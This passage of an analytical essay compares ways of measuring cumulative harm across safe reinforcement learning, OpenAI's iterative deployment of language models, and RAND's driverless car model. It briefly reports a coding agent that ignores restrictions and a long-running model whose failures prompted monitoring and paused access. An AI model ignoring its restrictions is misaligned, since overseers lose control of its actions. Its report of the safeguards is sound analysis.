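| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |

TRPO-Lagrangian produced the safer final policy of the two Lagrangian methods, but PPO-Lagrangian did less damage per step over the whole run. This is the same kind of reversal as with developers A and B, but it comes from real measurements.

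This is weak evidence, though. The cost rates differ by only about 8%, and by Ray and colleagues' own rule, final violations this close to zero may be noise. The reversal also appears in only three of the six smaller groups of environments they report. TRPO-Lagrangian is ahead on both safety metrics in the group with the simplest robot, and PPO-Lagrangian is ahead on both in the group with the car.

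Three runs per environment is also very few. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) repeated their training runs 20 times with different random numbers in *CRAX*, a newer and much faster test suite. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for a typical task was about 40% of the mean in either direction. With five runs, it was 22%. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely, but the next 17 gave different results.

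The two safety columns cover different periods and also count cost differently. Final violation includes only cost above the limit, while the cost rate includes all cost. A fair comparison of the end of training with the whole of it would use the same measure for both.

### Counting only the excess

Tomilin and colleagues do this with a measure they call *cumulative violation*:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(C(t) - d,\ 0\big)\, dt$$

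Here $C(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. Despite its name, the metric is an average over the run, so a score of 0.5 means that the agent exceeded the limit by half on average.

The clearest result comes from a task in which a simulated humanoid has to move fast without breaking a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues compared four algorithms on this measure, and all four were within the cost limit at the end. Three of them had exceeded it during training, one by an average of more than 100%. The end-state score therefore didn't show the difference in damage done, though FOCOPS, the only algorithm that stayed within the limit during training, barely learned the task.

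P3O had the largest overshoot and also learned fastest on average across the eight tasks. But an algorithm can sometimes do less damage without learning more slowly. Two Lagrangian methods learned at about the same average speed, and the one designed to damp swings in the penalty broke the limit less on every task where either broke it.

Counting only the excess can make a more harmful agent look safer. Suppose one agent has 24 collisions in every episode, and another has none in nine episodes and 74 in the tenth. With a limit of 25 per episode, the first has a cumulative violation of zero and the second about 0.2, although the first caused more than three times as many collisions. Ray and colleagues count all costs for roughly this reason, since equal sums usually mean equal risk. The cost rate seems the better measure of harm to the public, because the 24 permitted collisions affect people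 too. Cumulative violation is better for checking whether a developer kept to a rule.

A third method adds up the signed differences from the limit, so that a very safe episode can make up for a dangerous one. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this "error cancellation" and distinguish it from a sum that counts only the violations. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that cancellation lets an algorithm be unsafe in every second episode and still have zero regret. For example, if four episodes cause harm of 50, 0, 50 and 0 against a limit of 25, the signed differences add up to zero, while the violations alone add up to 50. Müller and colleagues object that driving too cautiously in the next episode doesn't undo a crash, and they prove that under their own algorithm the sum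 of violations grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

Those four episodes have the same cost rate as four episodes at 25 each. If every unit of cost is an equally serious injury, both sequences cause 100 injuries and should get the same harm score. The swings still matter to anyone choosing which version to keep, because training may stop on a bad one.

### The longest unsafe stretch

Total cost may also fail to show how harm is spread over time. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that one long violation can be worse than several brief ones. Their metric measures the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode as a fraction of the episode's length, then averages the worst results. They calculate it separately for each third of training.

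In one test, an agent has 50 steps to get as close as it can to the centre of a forbidden zone without entering it. The table compares CPO with WCSAC, an algorithm designed to guard against especially harmful outcomes.

| | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Final cost per episode (limit 5) | 8.28 | 0.01 |
| Cost rate over training | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Longest unsafe stretch, last third of training | 0.20 | 0.50 |

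WCSAC does better on the final policy, CPO does better on the longest stretch inside the zone, and their cost rates are tied. In its worst episodes late in training, WCSAC still spent about 25 steps in a row inside the zone, compared with 10 for CPO.

The new metric can also mislead. On the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest score in the last two thirds of training because it had stopped exploring and took a shortcut through the zone. Its final policy had a cost of 9 per episode, well over the limit. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading their metric alongside the cost curve, which would show that the policy exceeded the limit.

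### Limiting the damage in advance

All of these scores describe a run after the fact. Other researchers try to prove beforehand how much damage an algorithm can do.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a second model, the critic, to estimate how likely each action is to lead to catastrophic failure. The critic is trained to overestimate this risk. If an action looks too risky, the agent draws another, up to 100 times, and takes the least risky if none is acceptable. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that if the permitted chance of failure shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, total failures after $T$ steps grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. A hundred times as much training therefore raises the bound on total failures only tenfold, so the bound on failures per step falls tenfold.

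Bharadhwaj and colleagues say the agent cannot avoid every failure, because it learns what is dangerous only from a signal that it has failed. Even when they set the permitted chance of failure to zero, they saw quite a few failures early on, while the critic was still inaccurate.

A stronger guarantee caps the total violation, however long training continues. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that may be unsafe during an initial estimation phase but, with high probability, never afterwards. The total violation is then at most the number of episodes in that phase times the worst possible violation per episode.

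Removing even that initial damage requires prior knowledge. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, count regret only for algorithms whose every exploratory policy is safe:

$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_r^{\pi_k} - V_r^{\pi^*}\right), \quad \pi_k \in \Pi_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every } k$$

$V_r$ is the expected penalty for doing the task badly, $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, $\pi^*$ is the best safe policy, and $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of policies within the safety limit. The sum measures lost performance, because the condition already rules out safety violations.

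The algorithm has to start with a policy known to be safe, with a known safety margin. It uses this policy until it has enough data to explore, and then treats unfamiliar actions as more dangerous than they appear. The proven length of this initial period is inversely proportional to the square of the safety margin, so halving the margin quadruples the wait. Bura and colleagues tested the method on very small problems, one of which had three states and two actions.

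Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, applied a similar idea to a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. They began with a cautious policy from a simulator. At each step, their algorithm adds the safety penalty so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the penalty still to come if the car takes the new action and then returns to the cautious policy. If the total reaches a set limit, the cautious policy takes over. The algorithm runs riskier experiments only inside a model it learns from the car's data. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its penalty limit throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the original policy.

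This is good evidence that harmful trial and error isn't always necessary, even outside a simulator. But the proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the car's dynamics are smooth, with known bounds. The method also relies on resetting the car after each attempt, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work.

### From robots to products

Language models also go through reinforcement learning, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend safe exploration to models that learn from people's judgements of their replies. Because the developer might deploy an intermediate model, and evaluators also see replies from slightly altered copies, they require all of these models to stay within the harm limits. In their experiments, the new method stayed within the limits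 throughout, while a standard method repeatedly exceeded them but came closer to the best possible reward.

The algorithm requires a great deal of human labour because it never observes harm directly and has to infer it from people's noisy yes-or-no answers. The proven number of answers grows with the eighth power of the target's strictness, so getting twice as close to the best safe policy takes about 256 times as many. This algorithm, too, needs a starting model that is already safe by a known margin.

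For a company with a product on the market, the natural safe baseline is the previous version. Returning to it after a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is a slow, manual form of what the race car does within an episode. The previous version works as a baseline only if it is safe at the task in question, which is doubtful for the first product of its kind or for an ability the old version lacked. "Safe" in these proofs means that the expected harm is within a limit. Someone has to choose that limit, and in a public product the people who bear the permitted harm usually have no say in it.

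The cost rate formula is easy to apply to AI releases, since it averages harm over all use, but the harm is difficult to measure. Safety Gym has a predefined cost function, and its simulator records every unsafe step. No such function exists for bad medical advice or encouragement of a delusion, and much real harm goes unreported. Safety Gym also assigns the same cost of 1 to bumping a vase and colliding with a moving object, which is harmless in a simulation but would be indefensible in a safety record.

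An experimenter can give two algorithms exactly the same exposure, or amount of use, by fixing the number of training steps. But a company's exposure depends on how many customers it attracts, and its customers and attackers change their behaviour in response to each release.

Researchers can also repeat a simulated run 20 times to check whether a good score was luck, but a company has only one release history. If three training runs can agree by chance and mislead the experimenters, one company's low total harm is weak evidence that its way of releasing models is safe.

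## The argument for releasing early and learning from use

A robot can have most of its accidents in a simulator, but OpenAI has long argued that language models also need to be tested in real use, because no laboratory can reproduce everything that millions of people will do with them. This is one of its main reasons for iterative deployment. If the argument is right, a developer that accepts some harm early can cause less total harm than one that waits.

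### From GPT-2 to the present

OpenAI first released a language model in stages in 2019, because it worried that people would misuse GPT-2. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the gaps left time to study risks and benefits before each larger release. In August, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a finding by one of its research partners, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could still change its plan for the full model.

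OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes what the company had learned by the time it released the full model. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. When OpenAI checked the model for biases, it found that the field lacked standards for studying them. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

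Only the last of these findings came from watching the public. The rest came from surveys and laboratory work, and OpenAI's partners were already studying the full model before its release. GPT-2 is therefore better evidence for giving researchers early access than for learning from public use.

From June 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let selected customers use it through an API. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) states that deployment taught the company "far more than would have been possible through research alone". OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) makes the weaker claim that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The company still spent more than six months working on GPT-4's safety between training and release.

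OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* applied the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people can. It argued that a gradual transition would let people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* added that if AI improves without a sudden jump, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

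OpenAI's position in late 2026 is more guarded. In August, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

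OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. The company still wants to learn from use, but its employees now use a model before outsiders do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI has held back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

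### The quarrel over GPT-2

The 2025 post links the caution over GPT-2 to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed this history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He added that none of this depended on expecting a jump.

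The record mostly supports him. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that OpenAI adopted "staged release" in May, a few months after it first withheld the full code, so the plan was less settled at the start than his summary suggests. But by August OpenAI was recommending staged release, combined with sharing models among partners, as a foundation for publishing powerful models responsibly, so it doesn't look like a one-off precaution based on a mistaken forecast.

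OpenAI seems to have softened the passage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems. In the version on its site, OpenAI calls the caution "outsized" and says it "initially" didn't release the model.

Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the post treated concerns as alarmist, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". Evidence of a danger often consists of people getting hurt, so a developer that waits for overwhelming evidence may already have caused much of the cumulative harm it could have avoided.

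GPT-2's mild outcome doesn't show whether the caution was justified. The model may have been too weak to do much damage, or the delay may have helped, and there was no immediate full release to compare with.

### Five premises and a condition

The case for early release depends on five premises:

- Some faults show up only in real use.
- Mistakes cost less now than they will when models are more capable.
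- Lessons from one model apply to later ones.
- Developers fix faults before use grows much.
- Society adapts, by adjusting its laws, habits and defences while AI is still fairly weak.

Early release lowers the total only if the harm in the learning period is less than the harm that its lessons later prevent:

$$r_e E_e < (r_0 - r_1)\, E_l$$

Here $r_e$ is the harm rate in the learning period and $E_e$ is the exposure in that period. The later harm rate is $r_1$ with the lessons and $r_0$ without them, and $E_l$ is the later exposure over which the lessons stay useful. If the early users would otherwise have used something harmful, the left side should include only the extra harm. RAND modeled a similar trade-off in road deaths for driverless cars.

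Suppose a new AI service causes 6 harms per million conversations and handles 100 million conversations before its developer fixes the main faults, for a total of 600 harms. Because of what the developer learns, later versions cause 0.6 harms per million conversations instead of 1. Those versions handle 2 billion conversations, so the lessons prevent 800 harms, and releasing early reduces the total by 200.

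The result is fragile. Each of the other rows in the table changes one thing about the example.

| Case | Harm while learning | Later harm prevented | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 600 | 800 | 200 fewer |
| The fix takes until 200 million conversations | 1,200 | 800 | 400 more |
| The lessons are useful for only 1 billion conversations | 600 | 400 | 200 more |
| Private tests could have lowered the later rate to 0.8 anyway | 600 | 400 | 200 more |
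| A trial of 5 million conversations teaches three quarters as much | 30 | 600 | 570 fewer |

The last row is the biggest problem for a developer that wants a full launch. The launch prevents more later harm than the trial does, but its extra 95 million conversations cause 570 harms to prevent another 200. The developer has to show that early release is better than the least harmful other way of learning the same things, as well as better than doing nothing.

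### How well the premises hold

Real use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI had prepared for people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation, but it also found many other kinds of misuse, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of the model's outputs to prevent long misleading articles, but a pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

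Shevlane and colleagues give a general reason to expect such surprises: users find new applications and new ways of prompting a model, and the model may have to interact with other systems that keep changing.

But learning from use doesn't always require a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Limited use inside the company revealed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. This supports iterative deployment, as OpenAI says, but it is also evidence that a small, closely watched group of users can find serious faults.

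As in the bandit model, a developer can cause harm without learning from it. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had been slow to address some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It also said that its studies of its models' effects on society "often raised more questions than answers". If a developer can't detect a harm, that harm may add its full amount to the left side of the inequality and nothing to the right.

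The premise that mistakes do less harm now is plausible for early models. GPT-2 often lapsed into gibberish after a few paragraphs, which limited what anyone could do with it. But the premise gets weaker with every more capable release, and it fails once a single error could be catastrophic. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2025 post that a future model's risks may become unacceptable even given its benefits. It said it might then limit access to trusted users, or release technologies the AI has developed while keeping the AI itself private.

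*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the argument for gradual change doesn't support developing AI at full speed. If the aim is to let society adjust to weak systems, the natural policy is to release one and wait until people have adjusted before releasing the next. Releasing early and releasing often are separate decisions, and the premise about low stakes supports only the first. An early launch may even bring the dangerous period closer by attracting money and competitors, and the inequality has no term for this effect.

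Whether lessons from one model carry over to the next depends on how much the models change. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would all fit that pattern. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive". For example, tests designed for models that work in shorter bursts didn't catch the new failures in its long-running model.

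Tools seem to outlast findings about a particular model. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it thought of the model as an internal research project and did less than it might have to filter toxic text out of the training data. It later built classifiers to detect content that broke its rules, and used them to clean other models' training data.

Lessons from use can also become outdated even when the model stays the same. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, describes hospital systems for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The systems performed acceptably at launch, but when the Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients, several began to underestimate the risk for people with unusual symptoms.

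The record on fixing faults before use grows is mixed. OpenAI started GPT-3 with a private beta and dropped the waiting list only once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. But chatbot use grew quickly, and Mengesha and colleagues estimate that most of 2025's bad conversations involving self-harm came before the chatbots improved.

A fix also has to reach the people who need it. *Deployment corrections* (2023) urges developers to plan how they will respond if a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it couldn't do that with GPT-2 after publishing the weights.

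Society adapted to GPT-2 partly through changes in how other developers behaved. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and nobody had publicly released a full-size version. Other developers, including Hugging Face, explicitly adopted staged release. Defences against fake text made less progress. OpenAI thought a practical detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate, far above what it had achieved, and expected detection to get harder as models grew. It also acknowledged that publishing its detector would help people evade detection.

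Adaptation is hard to credit to the right developer. If schools or banks learn to defend themselves through experience with one company's early product, the benefit may appear in its competitors' harm totals. A company's own total can therefore understate the good done by an early release. It can also understate the damage, if attackers practise on that company's model and then use their skills on another's.

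### Cheaper ways to learn

Before launch, a developer can pay people to attack the model (*red-teaming*). It can also replay old conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. AI Brief (2026) reports that OpenAI has also replayed 120,000 runs of coding agents, using simulated tools so the agents' actions didn't affect live systems. These methods suit faults an expert can recognise from a transcript.

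A small trial exposes real people, but far fewer of them. If a fault occurs independently in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-pn}$$

A trial of 5 million conversations has a 99.3% chance of containing a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, but a 39% chance of containing one that occurs once in 10 million. A launch with 100 million conversations would almost certainly contain both. So the first few million conversations reveal most of the common faults, and the rest of the launch mainly reveals rare ones. Rare faults can still matter, since a once-in-10-million fault would occur about 200 times in 2 billion conversations.

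The formula makes both large launches and small trials look better than they are. In a large launch, a fault can occur many times before anyone notices it. For small trials, the formula assumes that the participants resemble the public. OpenAI's employees can discover that a coding agent ignores restrictions, but their use is unlikely to show how a lonely teenager will respond to a chatbot. Trials with trusted users also show little about what criminals will do.

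Staged access tries to get around this by widening the group of users step by step. *Staged release*, a forum post, tentatively suggests that developers first release a frontier model without letting users retrain it or connect it to powerful supporting software, and use this narrow release to find and fix problems. Developers could instead limit fuller access to trusted users, or to a group of others small enough to watch closely. Shevlane and colleagues warn that even a restricted release could be extremely dangerous if the model is sufficiently capable and badly aligned.

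OpenAI has used most of these methods, so in practice it has to decide how far to take them before opening a product to everyone. Critics think the company stops too soon. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, told Nolan that the 2025 post was an excuse to release products without first testing them properly in isolation. Nolan also notes that the post left out staged deployment, in which a small group uses a model before a larger group does.

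### What economists have found

Economists have modelled the same choice, and their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman imagine an economy whose sectors can switch to a more productive technology that may later prove harmful. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back. A disaster seems less likely with each year that passes without one, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

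Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. Faster growth raises the benefits, but it also raises what society stands to lose if the technology is harmful and hard to abandon. Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because other people bear part of the damage.

In their main model, society learns as time passes, however few sectors have adopted the technology, so waiting provides information without adding exposure. Joshua Gans questions this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). If people discover harms only by using AI, slow adoption also means slow learning. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because problems then appear sooner and regulators can react. He finds the case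 stronger when adoption is reversible.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles assume that society is very uncertain about an algorithm's harm to outsiders, and that a developer can run limited tests for such harm before full release. In their model, requiring tests or official approval doesn't produce the best outcome on its own, because a developer that doesn't pay for harm still has poor incentives when it decides what to build. But when testing is cheap, mandatory tests combined with legal liability come close to the best outcome, even if the developer can't pay for all the damage it might cause.

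These results are compatible. If knowledge comes with time, for example from laboratory research or other companies' accidents, a developer should wait. If knowledge comes only from use, the developer will learn little by waiting. If a small test can provide most of that knowledge, the developer should run the test before launch.

AI fits each description for some faults. Gans's argument is strongest for faults that appear only with many users or long use, and it requires someone to measure the harm. It gives less support to releasing models whose weights can't be recalled. None of the three models includes an estimate of an actual chatbot's harm rates, so they help identify what a developer should find out, but they can't show whether a given launch was justified.

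### Who bears the early harm

Even when the inequality holds, the people harmed by early release may not be the people it spares. In the original example, early release harms 600 people to spare 800 others. The total number of people harmed falls by 200, but the 600 might reasonably ask why they had to be harmed for the benefit of others. Some of them, such as people who receive AI-written spam, may never have used the product. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry would be allowed to do it.

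Medical researchers also expose people to risk to learn, but they work under rules. They must explain the known risks to volunteers and get their informed consent, and volunteers can leave at any time. Many large trials have a data monitoring board, a group of independent experts who examine the results as they come in and can recommend ending the trial. The researchers usually write down in advance what results would make them stop.

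An AI developer could set a stopping rule too. Suppose it expects 5 serious harms in the first million conversations and promises to pause if it counts 12. If harms occur independently and the expectation is right, the chance of a needless pause is about 0.5%. If the true rate is three times as high, the chance of a pause within the first million conversations is about 82%. The rule depends on the developer counting harms accurately. OpenAI took a step toward such a rule when it listed findings that might stop the full release of GPT-2, though it set no numbers.

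OpenAI now has some controls for stopping. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's systems automatically pause a research model's work if the model reaches the internet. But those controls apply before release, and the company still judges itself on some important matters. Outside parties test its most capable models, but its own Safety Advisory Group handles disputes over whether to disclose a safety incident.

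The philosopher Ibo van de Poel adapted the ethics of medical research to new technologies in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He treats introducing a technology whose effects are not yet known as an experiment on society, and lists 16 conditions for doing it responsibly. One is that there is no other reasonable way to learn the same things, which rules out using the public to find faults that red-teaming would have found. Others require the experimenters to contain the risks, monitor them, expand gradually and be willing to stop.

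Van de Poel also requires that a democratically legitimate body has approved the experiment, and that people know about it, can influence it and can withdraw. Vulnerable people should be left out, get extra protection or benefit especially from the technology. The risks and benefits have to be fairly distributed, and any harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

By these standards, GPT-2's release did well on gradual expansion but badly on reversibility. A chatbot on the developer's own servers is easier to withdraw, but launching it to the public with no special protection for vulnerable users fails some of the other conditions.

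One reply is that nobody has to use a chatbot and that users accept its terms. This has some force for adults who know the product is new and makes mistakes. But it doesn't cover people who are affected without using the product, and agreeing to use a product isn't the same as agreeing to help find its faults. Nor can anyone give fully informed consent when the risks aren't yet known, which is partly why van de Poel supplements individual consent with collective approval. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI also said that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in its development, but they have little say when a company decides on its own when to launch.

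Supporters of early release can also point out that delay harms people. If a chatbot gives good medical advice to people who can't see a doctor, holding it back for a year harms some of them, and they didn't consent to that either. This is a serious reply, and it is why the comparator matters. But the argument applies only to products that help people now. A developer that justifies an unsafe product by its future improvements can't also claim that early users are better off with it.

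Medicine faces the same tension and doesn't resolve it by maximising lives saved. Chakraborty wants to judge clinical AI partly by its cumulative regret, but accepts that this could encourage unethical experiments and argues that ethical and safety requirements should limit what the system may try. For AI releases, that would mean using the inequality to choose only among launches that already meet some minimum standard of protection.

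Compensation would partly answer the fairness objection. If a developer had to pay the people its early versions harmed, those people would no longer bear all the losses while others benefit from the lessons. The developer would also have a reason to run the trial with 30 expected harms before the launch with 600.

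## Driverless cars, where the total has been estimated

Driverless cars raise the same choice between releasing early and waiting. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND, is a clear example of judging release policies by cumulative harm. It estimates how many people would die on US roads over the following decades under each policy.

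### RAND's model

The model estimates yearly road deaths in two futures, one with driverless cars and one without. The user supplies the assumptions: how fast driving grows, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, when driverless cars arrive and how widely they spread, how safe they are at first and later, whether they make people travel more, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that the model only calculates what follows from these assumptions and doesn't predict any of them.

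Leaving out extra travel, the core of the calculation is

$$\text{lives saved} = \sum_t D_t \times s_t \times g_t$$

where $D_t$ is the number of deaths expected in year $t$ without driverless cars, $s_t$ is the share of miles that driverless cars take over, and $g_t$ is how much safer they are than human drivers. This is the cumulative harm formula with human driving as the comparator.

Kalra and Groves compared three policies across 500 possible futures. The policies allow sales once the cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones over 15 years in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years, it saved more lives in all conditions, in many cases by more than half a million.

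RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of these futures in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than humans | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

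RAND gives two reasons for the result. Driverless cars improve mainly by driving in new road conditions, so a large fleet in public use improves faster than a small test fleet. The first cars are also already safer than the average human driver, so replacing human drivers with them saves lives on average from the first day.

Under the second assumption, early release is very unlikely to cause more total deaths than waiting. Extra travel is one way it could, since a fleet that has 10% fewer deaths per mile but drives 15% more miles kills 3.5% more people.

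RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and says this did not influence the work. Anyone can check the result by changing the inputs.

### Which assumptions do the work

A simplified version of the model shows where the 1.1 million comes from. It assumes that 40,000 Americans would die on the roads every year without driverless cars, and that adoption and safety both increase linearly between the dates in the table. Early release then saves 840,000 lives by 2070, and late release saves 432,000. Both figures are lower than RAND's, which allow for growing traffic, but the ratio between them is almost the same.

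Early release saves 408,000 more lives than late release, 120,000 of them before 2040. The other 288,000 are saved afterwards, when the cars are equally safe under both policies but early release has more of them on the road. So about 70% of the advantage comes from the head start in adoption. Learning on the road matters less in this comparison than RAND suggests, because the late cars become nearly perfect only five years after the early ones.

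In his blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, Brad Templeton, who writes about driverless cars, explicitly assumes that if deployment starts a year later, it reaches saturation roughly a year later.

The next table changes the assumptions of the simplified model.

| Change | Saved by early release | Saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 840,000 | 432,000 |
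| The first cars are twice as deadly as humans, but still 90% safer by 2035 | 807,000 | 432,000 |
| Simulation teaches as fast as the road, so waiting ends in 2035 | 840,000 | 576,000 |
| The same, and adoption catches up at once | 840,000 | 783,000 |
| The first cars are twice as deadly, simulation teaches as fast, adoption catches up, and waiting ends when the cars match humans | 807,000 | 815,000 |
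| A crash halts early release from 2025 to 2040, and adoption restarts from zero | 327,000 | 432,000 |

Starting with cars twice as deadly as human drivers barely changes the total. The cars cause about 8,300 extra deaths in the first eight years, when few of them are on the road, but they save far more lives later. This result holds only if the cars improve on schedule. If they stayed twice as deadly and regulators took ten years to withdraw them, they would cause 40,000 extra deaths. Protecting against that outcome is probably the most useful feature of RAND's starting point, which is cars 10% safer than human drivers.

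Good simulation alone doesn't make waiting the better policy either. Waiting is better in the fifth row only because the first cars are dangerous, simulation replaces road experience, and the public adopts the late cars as if they had been on sale all along. Kalra and Groves considered rapid improvement without widespread deployment. They thought it implausible, and found that it could at best make waiting as good as early release.

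The last row should worry supporters of early release, because in this version of the model a halt of a little over ten years eliminates the whole advantage.

### Backlash, and what happened to Cruise

Kalra told RAND's writer that a backlash against a crash "could grind the industry to a halt", even if the car was relatively safe, and that this could cause the greatest loss of life. She concluded that the right threshold probably lies between just better than average and nearly perfect.

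The public may want driverless cars to be much more than 10% safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite research from 2018 suggesting that people might tolerate a driverless car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only one a hundred times as safe.

Events at Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, tested Kalra's warning in 2023. In March, one of its cars ran into the back of a San Francisco bus because of a software defect. Koopman recalls in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* that in June Cruise still promised on its website that "Safety never takes a backseat". In October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused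 the company of withholding footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

According to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programmes were this one and one in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. But the industry as a whole kept going. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, increased its driverless miles in San Francisco from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024.

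The backlash has so far fallen on the company that had the crash, a milder outcome than Kalra feared. But two cases are weak evidence, and Cruise's handling of the footage probably contributed as much to the backlash as the crash did. In a harm total, the dragging counts as one serious injury.

### The record by 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

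| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Crashes avoided | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 | 95% |

Multiplying rate by exposure gives about 182 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, against about 1,023 for human drivers. As with the chatbots, the number of incidents can rise while the rate falls. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although crashes per mile fell.

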